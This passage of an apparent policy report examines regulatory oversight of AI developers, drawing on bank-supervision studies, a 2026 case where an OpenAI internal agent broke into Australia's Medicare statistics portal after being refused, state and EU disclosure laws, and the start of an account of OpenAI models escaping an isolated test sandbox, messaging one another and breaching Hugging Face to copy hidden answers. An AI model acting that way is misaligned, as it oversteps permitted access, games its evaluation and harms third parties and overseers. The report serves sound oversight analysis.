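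*The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2024) found much the same after 11 office closures at three federal regulators between 2002 and 2013. The paper covers community banks, which are small and receive visits from travelling examiners. Affected banks increased their lending by 6–10%, mostly in riskier categories such as commercial property. A standard measure of a bank's risk of insolvency worsened by 19–32% of its average, and the banks were slower to set money aside for bad loans. Risk increased more where the new office was farther away. Banks that lost their office before the financial crisis of 2008–09 were more likely to fail during it.

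Lim and colleagues acknowledge that extra lending might have helped borrowers if supervisors had been too strict, but the extra failures suggest that bank supervisors had been preventing real harm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?* (2026) describes a related worry about company managers. If close scrutiny stops them from smoothing over a bad year in the accounts, they may avoid risky projects that would benefit shareholders. The researchers test this using the SEC's 2007 reorganisation, which promoted its six district offices to regional status.

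Moving a regulator's office can also weaken supervision if experienced staff quit, even when the new location is easier to travel from. In 1983, the body that supervised savings and loan associations (lenders that mostly financed homes) in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, partly because Dallas had better flights for visiting them. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, report that 37 of the 48 supervision employees resigned rather than move. That left two field agents to watch almost 500 lenders across 550,000 square miles. The lenders raised their risky property investments by about seven percentage points of assets. The additional risk-taking stopped two years later, after regulators brought in examiners and supervisors from other parts of the country.

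### When nearby supervisors go easy

Closeness can also make a supervisor lenient. Madison expected a single interest to dominate a small community more easily than a large one, and evidence from state bank supervision gives this some support. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Each examination produces a rating from 1 (best) to 5. Turns follow the calendar, so federal examiners do not systematically arrive when a bank is in trouble.

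*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners gave more upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The average difference in ratings was about a third of the normal variation in a single bank's rating over time. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital while a federal supervisor was in charge, and states with more lenient supervisors had higher rates of bank failure.

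Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors were most lenient with banks when the local economy was doing badly, and unemployment was the strongest predictor of leniency. Small budgets and a shortage of skilled staff also mattered. They found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks. A rule against taking industry jobs, meant to prevent regulatory capture, would therefore not address leniency by an honest official who worries that a tough rating will make the town lose its main lender.

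Physical distance probably did not cause the difference in ratings, since both sets of examiners visited the banks. The examiners differed in whom they answered to and what resources they had. Something similar happened after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 moved midsize investment advisers from the SEC to state regulators. Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, found that client complaints against these advisers rose by 30–40% of their usual rate, compared with advisers who stayed with the SEC. Complaints rose more where the state regulator had fewer resources. Distance seems to have mattered here too, because advisers farther from their regulators responded more to the weaker oversight.

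Federal supervisors can be lenient too. The Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw Washington Mutual, the largest bank to fail in American history. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act abolished the agency and divided its banks among other federal supervisors. *The Death of a Regulator* finds that the share of bad loans at these banks then rose by 0.4 percentage points, about 30% of the average for all banks, and attributes the rise to closer scrutiny by the new supervisors.

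The findings on closed offices and on lenient states are compatible if a regulator can be near a firm without depending on its local economy. The OCC's field examiners worked near the banks but answered to Washington, so they had good access and less reason to protect the local economy. A government that stations resident inspectors at a firm is trying to get the same combination.

Keeping government far from business may not prevent capture. American state capitals offer a rough test, since some are close to most of the state's people and others are remote. In *Isolated Capital Cities, Accountability and Corruption*, Campante and Do (2014) found more corruption, measured mainly by federal convictions of public officials, in states with isolated capitals. To check that corrupt politicians had not chosen remote capitals, they used a state's geographical centre and the location of its good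 land to predict how isolated the capital would be, and the result held. Remote capitals also attracted more campaign money, the opposite of what we would expect if isolation protected officials from wealthy interests.

Their explanation is close to Brutus's worry about voters who cannot watch their rulers. Newspapers covered state politics less when their readers lived far from the capital, and voters there knew less about state politics and turned out less often. Papers cover what their readers care about, so they did not make up for distance as Hamilton had expected. Campante (2014) notes that online media neglect faraway places at least as much, so the web has not obviously helped. This evidence comes from only 50 states and concerns citizens watching a government rather than a government watching a firm. It suggests, though, that a regulator far from the public may face less pressure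 to do its job.

### How much of this applies to AI

Nobody appears to have measured whether distance affects how well governments supervise AI developers. There is little to measure yet, because the state laws are so new and there are only a few frontier developers, compared with thousands of banks in these studies. For now, any conclusion about AI has to rely on analogy with banks.

Travel costs probably matter much less for AI. Kedia and Rajgopal point out that distance makes vague or sensitive information harder to pass on, but not information that is easy to write down. Much of the evidence about an AI model is easy to send. A tester in London can question a model as well as one in San Francisco can, and a developer can send a log to Canberra in seconds. A regulator can also afford to fly to every frontier developer. In the worked example, a regulator that inspects every firm still detects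 only half the violations. For AI, most of the difficulty probably lies in detecting violations during inspections.

The bank studies are a reason not to rely on digital evidence alone, because headquarters already had the banks' figures and they were not enough. An examiner on site checks the figures, reads the loan files and meets the managers, whereas a remote AI regulator sees the logs that a developer chose to keep and send.

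The pandemic forced some regulators to work remotely. The Food and Drug Administration postponed most factory inspections in March 2020, asked drug makers for records instead, and later examined some sites by live video. In 2021 guidance, the agency said these remote evaluations did not count as inspections. This episode is a poor test of what inspectors miss by staying away, because the pandemic also disrupted the factories.

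The size of the firms is another reason for caution. Since 2014, the European Central Bank has directly supervised about 130 of the European Union's most important banks, taking over from national authorities. Lim and colleagues cite research showing that these banks then reduced their lending and their leverage (how far they rely on borrowed money), so a more distant supervisor made them more cautious. They suggest that a central supervisor can spread the cost of expertise across several large, complex banks, for which local knowledge matters less. OpenAI and Google are more like those banks than like a community lender in Arkansas. This favours one national or international regulator over many small ones close to the companies, provided it has enough staff, which the Dallas supervisor lacked in 1983.

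The evidence on leniency is more worrying for California. State officials there may have reason to protect an industry that employs their voters and pays state taxes, as state bank supervisors did when unemployment rose. Australian officials have a much smaller industry to protect, so they might be stricter, but they also know less about what happens inside the companies.

Becker's model also assumes that a firm knows when it is breaking a rule. A developer may not know what its AI model has done, as may have happened when Anthropic's model submitted visa applications. A penalty can still encourage a developer to look harder for problems, but one that applies only to problems it knew about gives it a reason not to look. So the date a developer found out matters as much as the date it told a government. Individual incidents in which both dates are public are the closest thing to data on AI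 so far.

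## Why did Australia learn of the OpenAI Medicare breach 12 weeks late?

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government 83 days later. On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Most of the dates below come from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an account of those documents in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine.

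| Date in eastern Australia | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am (18 June in the US) | 0 | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| 12 August | 54 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September, 2.42am | 83 | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | 84 | Agency staff find the email |
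| 15 September | 88 | They confirm the weakness and tell the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator hear |
| 24 September | 97 | Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, tells the public |

### What the agent reached

OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in different parts of Victoria. The company uses questions like this to train models to find and analyse published information. The model was experimental, for internal use only, and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. When it had trouble getting the figures, it entered parts of the site that it had no permission to use. This account comes from OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), much of which appears in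 IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

The portal holds totals, such as the number of Medicare services and vaccinations, but no individual's claims, bank details or medical history, according to RTVI's *«Не принял отказ»*. The agent retrieved some of these statistics along with internal files, and wrote files to the server. Some of the statistics were not public at the time, but the government did not consider them especially sensitive and has since published them.

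OpenAI's agents had also been active on three other Australian sites, belonging to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. On 24 September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called those visits "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had obtained technical configuration data from the New South Wales and Victorian bodies, but no individual's records. Ministers had begun to reassure the public while they were still finding out what had happened.

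Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor, which seems fair. OpenAI might have given notice sooner if it had found patient records in the data the agent took, but it didn't find anything for almost eight weeks.

### The 54 days before OpenAI knew

OpenAI began reviewing its agents' past activity only after its models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, in July. The review covered billions of training and evaluation runs and had found the Medicare breach by 12 August. Staff may have spotted the breach slightly before recording it, in which case OpenAI took more than 29 days to give notice.

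The information gap during these 54 days was technical, and OpenAI itself did not know what its model had done. Even a regulator with full legal power to question OpenAI in July would have learned nothing about the Medicare breach, because nobody at the company knew about it. A duty to report incidents would not have helped either if the deadline ran from the day the developer found out.

Governments could not easily have searched for other cases themselves. In October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing for its search, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At that rate, the American government's centre for testing AI models would use up its annual budget in less than three weeks.

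Watching the agents as they worked would have been quicker and cheaper than searching the records afterwards. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the June breach and alerted staff to review it urgently. Some evidence supports this. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had alerted New South Wales to another hack the week before within 48 hours. But that is one case, from a fortnight when the company was under intense scrutiny.

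Australia had no way to require such monitoring or to check that it worked. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) that the country had no federal oversight of AI models. The most useful remedy for the 54 days would have been a requirement, in place before the breach, that OpenAI describe how it supervised internal agents, as Charnock and colleagues propose. A regulator could then have seen in the spring that experimental models were using the live internet with reduced safeguards, and asked who would notice if one misbehaved. An official might not have thought to ask, since OpenAI itself tightened those controls only after the breaches came to light.

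Services Australia might also have caught the agent. According to Albanese, the site repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent got in, and the server belonged to Services Australia. But Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

Researchers at Transluce, an American organisation, also found public messages that OpenAI's agents had left on a German programming site. *Open IA invade site com dados da saúde pública da Austrália* (Rios, 2026) reports that about a dozen agents mentioned the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare more than 300 times, beginning in May and increasingly from 17 June. An Australian official who had read the messages might have had a few weeks' warning, though nobody in Canberra had any particular reason to look there.

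### The 29 days before OpenAI gave notice

From 12 August, OpenAI knew what its model had done, but no Australian law required it to tell anyone. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had been trying to come up with a standard for its "voluntary actions". Australia already requires firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, and TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes this rule as a possible model for regulating AI companies. A 72-hour limit running from 12 August would have brought the notice forward by 26 days.

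Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the organisations affected, and that its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with their technical counterparts. He accepted that neither reason was good enough, and said the company now gives notice even when it has only partial information.

Wanting more facts is a weak excuse for the month's delay, because the email OpenAI then sent was short and contained a mistake. It ran to five paragraphs, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which cites Guardian Australia. In it, OpenAI's security team wrote that they had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys that give access to a system). In its apology 18 days later, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. First reports of incidents often contain mistakes, but waiting a month did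 not prevent this one, and Services Australia lost a month in which it could have checked its own server.

OpenAI treated the breach as a technical matter, which explains where it sent the email. Security researchers use that mailbox to tell Services Australia about weaknesses, and OpenAI wrote to it about a "security vulnerability". An outside researcher who finds a flaw would normally do the same. But OpenAI was also reporting that its own model had used the flaw to enter a government system, so more people needed to know than the staff who repair websites. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, complained that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was none of these, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

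On 1 September, 20 days after OpenAI documented the breach, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in San Francisco. HotNews.ro reports that critics faulted the company for not raising the breach there. Altman may not have known about it, but somebody at OpenAI did, and regulators depend partly on how a company passes news up to its executives.

Days before it sent the email, and after a Reuters story about a different incident, OpenAI said publicly that it and others needed to be more open about unintended behaviour by AI. It added that it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world, as Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reported. At that point, Australia's government still did not know that one of its websites was involved.

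### The nine days inside the government

OpenAI sent the email in the middle of Wednesday morning in California, which was 2.42am on Thursday in Canberra. The time difference delayed its discovery by a few hours at most. The mailbox caused more of the delay because staff checked it only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. With daily checks, staff should still have found the email within about 24 hours, but it took 35 and a half, so either the checks were irregular or staff missed the email during one of them.

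Staff began assessing the email on Friday afternoon, started testing whether the weakness was real on Monday, and confirmed it on Tuesday with help from specialists who test systems by attacking them. This was an ordinary case of technical distance, since the agency had to work out whether a stranger's claim was true. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and a phone call from either side would probably have saved a day or two.

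Four of the nine days passed after the agency knew the claim was true. Services Australia told the Australian Cyber Security Centre on 15 September, but the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the government's AI testing specialists at the AI Safety Institute did not hear until the 19th. None of the three kinds of distance between a regulator and a developer explains this part of the delay, because everyone involved worked for the same government. Albanese left for California on 18 September to meet technology company leaders about online safety, and learned of the breach that weekend.

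Requiring OpenAI to report to one named office would have removed most of these nine days, provided the office had staff on call and standing instructions to tell ministers and the AI Safety Institute immediately. The public then waited another five days. In their messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

Ministers directed their public criticism at OpenAI, and Albanese called both the delay and the way the company gave notice unacceptable. The documents Gallagher tabled are the closest the government has come to admitting that its own mailbox was part of the problem.

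Services Australia has a poor record of reporting its own breaches. A federal audit found that it notified the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches between 2018–19 and 2024–25, 117 of them at least 50 days after becoming aware of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Unlike this breach, many of those began with customers being tricked into giving away their sign-in details. But the law gave the agency 30 days to assess a suspected breach, and its internal auditors found in 2023 that it was missing that limit. OpenAI, with no legal deadline, took 29 days. A deadline will not do much for Australia if the regulator never checks whether it is met.

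### What Australia plans to change

Albanese set up a taskforce on 24 September to review the breach, and on 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It has not published the full report, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons, so outsiders can read the recommendations but not the detailed findings about what went wrong. The agent broke no current Australian law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The federal police have not opened a criminal investigation and say nobody has formally reported a crime.

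The government plans a new AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents to it quickly. The AI Safety Institute would do the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The reviewers recommended a fixed time limit for reports, and companies that meet it can expect some protection from penalties. The government has not said how long the limit will be. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

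A time limit would deal with the 29 days, and two other proposals bear on the 54. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ* reports that the government is considering a duty to maintain safety controls at every stage of a model's development and use, which would cover experimental models like the one that entered the Medicare portal. The reviewers also suggested a criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm done by a model it developed. Unlike a deadline that starts only when a company learns of a breach, the offence would give companies a reason to look for breaches, because a company that had not monitored its agents would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable steps.

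Enforcing either law against a company in California will be harder than passing it. The US government has already called Australia's plans for online safety rules censorship. Australia's strongest leverage is probably commercial, since OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre on the edge of Sydney and wants more business in the country. Australian security agencies also want American developers to train models in Australia, because they think this would give the government "access and influence".

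The accepted recommendations include changes to cybersecurity reporting by government agencies, which might shorten the nine days. Prins Ralston, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the government would find the skilled people to carry out its plans. The government expects to publish details of its national AI standards by the end of 2026 and to bring a bill to parliament in 2027.

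## What must developers disclose, and does disclosure work?

When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal in June 2026, California law had required large AI developers for almost six months to publish how they manage the risks of using their own models internally. Disclosure is information that a developer publishes or files with a government on a schedule, or at a set event such as a product launch, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Governments have adopted it more readily than any other remedy for the information gap, partly because it takes little work from officials, who do not have to visit the company or know what to ask.

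### The four laws

Three American states and the European Union have disclosure laws that cover the most capable models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Registration from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
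| Large developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same as California | Same, plus a yearly audit report with redactions | A summary of training content |
| Government receives in confidence | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus owners and contacts | Same as New York | Technical documentation, and risk reports on the most capable models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

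The three state laws share most of their wording. California's SB 53 requires every company that trains a frontier model to publish a short report when it releases one (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report gives the company's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, and its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A regulator could not judge from this whether the model is dangerous. Only large developers (those above the $500 million revenue threshold) must provide safety information, and only they can be fined for breaking these rules. California's legislators wanted to spare smaller companies, but a small company with a very capable model could skip its report without risking a fine.

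A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. The framework covers ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has become dangerous, how it secures unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risk of models evading oversight during internal use. With each new model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

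The most useful provision for a regulator is probably California's requirement that large developers send its Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state's public records law does not apply to these summaries, so the public will not see them. They are the only routine source of information on internal deployment that the Act gives officials, and the wording has two weaknesses. A developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office, whereas New York and Illinois have to agree to one. Also, a developer that carried out no assessments would have nothing to summarise. It would probably be breaking its own framework, which has to explain how it assesses these risks, but officials would have to notice that the summaries were missing and ask why.

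New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's, and the remaining differences mostly favour the regulator. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the new state office require more reporting by rule and share the internal-use summaries with "other governmental entities". California's sharing clause covers incident reports and reports from employees, but not the summaries. Australian officials are therefore more likely to receive a summary from New York than from California, if they receive one at all.

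New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out a register that will list each company's office addresses in the state, three contacts who must handle government inquiries and, if the company is private, the owners with 5% or more. The contacts help governments reach the right person at a company, whereas in the Medicare case OpenAI had to find the right mailbox in a foreign government. A company that fails to register pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers.

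Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It is the first American law to require independent audits of AI developers. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to judge whether it has substantially complied with the Act and to assess its internal controls in detail. Lawmakers postponed the audits from 2027 and clarified the auditors' qualifications after Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and others raised concerns, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

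### Europe's documents and its first requests

The EU's AI Act applies much more widely than the American state laws. Any company that sells a general-purpose AI model in the EU must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models, starting at about 10²⁵ computing operations in training (a tenth of the American threshold), must also address large-scale risks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among these risks, and the American states' definition of catastrophic risk leaves out both.

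Companies can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to give the Commission's AI Office unredacted access to its safety framework, and a report on each new model's risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. (A separate code on labelling AI-generated content had more than 180 signatories by August 2026.)

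Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

The Commission used its new powers within a month. In late August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, independent evaluation and post-release monitoring. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training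 content nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

Those 30 companies are some of the best evidence so far on compliance with a disclosure law. The duty to publish a summary had applied for a year without enforcement, and dozens of companies had not published one. Some may not have had to yet, because models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A request for information from the AI Office is also a preliminary step and does not establish that a company broke the law. If the Office finds the answers inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support that work and opened a channel for complaints from firms that build on the models, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

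### Holding companies to their own words

The American laws set few safety standards of their own. They require a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the state attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own rules. This approach spares legislators from deciding what a safe model looks like and lets the people who know most about the technology write the rules. But a company can promise little in its framework, which leaves the attorney general little to enforce. The company can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

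Vague wording can protect a company too. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the framework seemed to call for protection against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The group could make its complaint only because OpenAI had to publish both the framework and the model's rating, so disclosure at least let outsiders notice a possible problem within days of the release. But whether OpenAI had broken the law depended on the meaning of a sentence it had written itself, and it was the obvious authority on that meaning.

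A New York bill would reduce this problem by having the state office set minimum standards for the frameworks. The bill went to a Senate committee in May 2026, according to Legilist's *S 10456* (2026).

### Can anyone compare the answers?

A disclosure is much more useful to a regulator if it can be compared with other companies' disclosures. Suppose one developer gives its model 200 attempts at a set of hacking tasks, with specialist tools, and reports that it solved 40% of them. A rival allows ten attempts without tools and reports 15%. The rival's model may be more dangerous despite its lower score. All three state laws let each company define its own danger thresholds and choose its own tests. Illinois will require the summaries in a machine-readable format, which will make such figures easier to collect but no more comparable.

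Before the American laws took effect, companies varied widely in how much they disclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the published material of 13 companies against 100 questions about how they build their models and what happens after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, though some of the fall reflects harder questions. Companies were still most secretive about training data, computing power and the effects of their models on the public.

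*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%. This suggests that a regulator could raise standards a good deal by requiring each company to do what one of its competitors already does.

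Both studies graded documents rather than conduct. They also cover a period when disclosure was mostly voluntary, so they provide a baseline for judging the new laws but little evidence of whether those laws work.

### Can anyone check them?

The Toxics Release Inventory, the best-known disclosure regime in environmental law, relies on figures that companies supply and nobody checks. The US Congress created it after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Since 1987, factories have had to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the results. The economist James Hamilton found that when the first figures came out in 1989, the publicly traded companies in them lost an average of $4.1 million each in stock market value in a day. Reported releases fell by nearly half between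 1988 and 1999.

That fall is weaker evidence for disclosure than it seems. Other pollution laws became stricter in the same years, and there are no earlier figures for comparison. The companies also estimated their own releases. When Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors in 2006, they found that large reported reductions did not always match what was in the air. For lead and nitric acid, which are heavily regulated, the pattern of digits in the reported numbers also suggested inaccurate reporting.

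AI regulators have no instrument that measures internal deployment directly, the way an air monitor measures pollution. Illinois' audits come closest among the provisions of the three state laws, and only they regularly send an outsider into a company to compare its documents with its conduct. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes, and any other material the auditor reasonably needs. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

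The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and there is good evidence that this arrangement can distort audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution for the state regulator. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, the regulator randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories. A central fund paid these auditors, and other staff repeated some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories responded by polluting less. Illinois could copy most of these reforms without changing what the auditors examine.

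Finding suitable auditors may be harder. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, notes that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the companies. If only a few firms qualify, each will depend on a handful of very large clients, and assigning auditors at random would help less than it did in Gujarat.

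### Is the information in time, and who reads it?

The state laws require a developer to publish its report on a new model by the time it releases the model. If the developer publishes on release day, a regulator who finds something alarming in the report can act only after the public has the model. For internal models, the delay can be up to three months.

The Medicare breach shows the limits of regular disclosure. If OpenAI filed its summaries at the end of each calendar quarter, the June summary would have left out the breach because OpenAI had not yet found it. The next summary would have reached California officials at the end of September, almost three weeks after OpenAI emailed Services Australia. Even then, OpenAI could have left the breach out, because a breach of a statistics website is far below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk. Regular disclosure works better for information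 that changes slowly, such as whether a company monitors its internal agents at all. Incident reporting, which has its own deadlines, is better suited to telling officials about particular events.

Who reads a disclosure can matter as much as what it contains. The US government had long posted mines' safety violations online when the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include these records in their financial reports. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) found that safety citations at these owners' mines fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to other owners' mines, although the records were already public. They also found signs that investors had started paying attention, which gave managers a reason to care. But output per worker fell by about 0.9%.

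This is the most encouraging result for AI disclosure, but it depended on investors who could hurt the company by selling its shares. The internal-use summaries go to a few officials, and California's law limits access to staff with a specific need to know. Those officials cannot order a developer to stop using a model, but they can refer a suspected violation to the attorney general, whose maximum fine is $1 million.

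### Trade secrets, security and paperwork

Developers' strongest objection is that disclosure gives away trade secrets. The laws in all three states are generous on this point and let a company redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. In Illinois, it can also require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes.

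These protections go too far when they apply to the regulator. Illinois requires a company to send the state a redacted copy of the audit report, and the company may still redact the report if officials ask for access to it. The developer's private auditor will therefore know more about the developer than the government does. The Act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public records requests, so its drafters apparently thought officials might have one, but they gave officials no right to ask for it. California's law requires companies to keep the full documents but has no clause letting the emergency office inspect them, although the attorney general could seek them in a lawsuit.

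The Toxics Release Inventory handles trade secrets better. A factory can withhold a chemical's name from the public, but it must give the name to the EPA and justify the secrecy. Charnock and colleagues propose the same approach for AI. The state laws could likewise require developers to give regulators unredacted frameworks and audit reports and justify any redactions in the public versions. Europe's code already comes close to this.

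Developers' fear of leaks has some basis. In 2016, hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and read company results before publication, and traders made at least $4.1 million from the information. Details of a frontier model's safeguards could be worth more than early access to a company's results. A regulator can lower the risk by reading the most sensitive documents at the developer's office instead of storing copies. Illinois lets companies require this of their auditors. It would be slower, but there are only a few companies to visit.

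The objection that disclosure creates too much paperwork is weaker for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins told clients that a developer already complying with the California and New York laws would need only modest adjustments for Illinois, and no significant new spending for more than a year. Companies can also meet the publication rules with the model reports they already issue. In New York and Illinois, companies cover the cost of administering the laws, so taxpayers do not pay for regulators to read the disclosures.

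A more serious version of the objection concerns the time officials have to read disclosures. If ten companies file quarterly summaries in New York, its office will receive 40 a year, plus ten frameworks and a report on each new model. A competent team could manage that. The reading would grow if legislators added a required topic after every scandal, and the office might then spend all its time checking that documents were complete, with none left to check whether they were true.

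## When must a developer report an incident?

Incident reporting means notifying an authority that a particular harmful or dangerous event has happened. A law that requires it has to define which events count and how long the developer has to report them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers. Both companies published detailed accounts of the breach, but it is doubtful that any current American state law would have required OpenAI to report it.

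### How the breach came to light

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, a model has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran the models in an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, might hold the answers, so they broke into its servers and copied some private data.

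A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had set the agents separate tasks, but they left one another messages and shared what they found. About 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible.

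| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message system, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 5–8 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security staff repair the package service, but agents find another way out |
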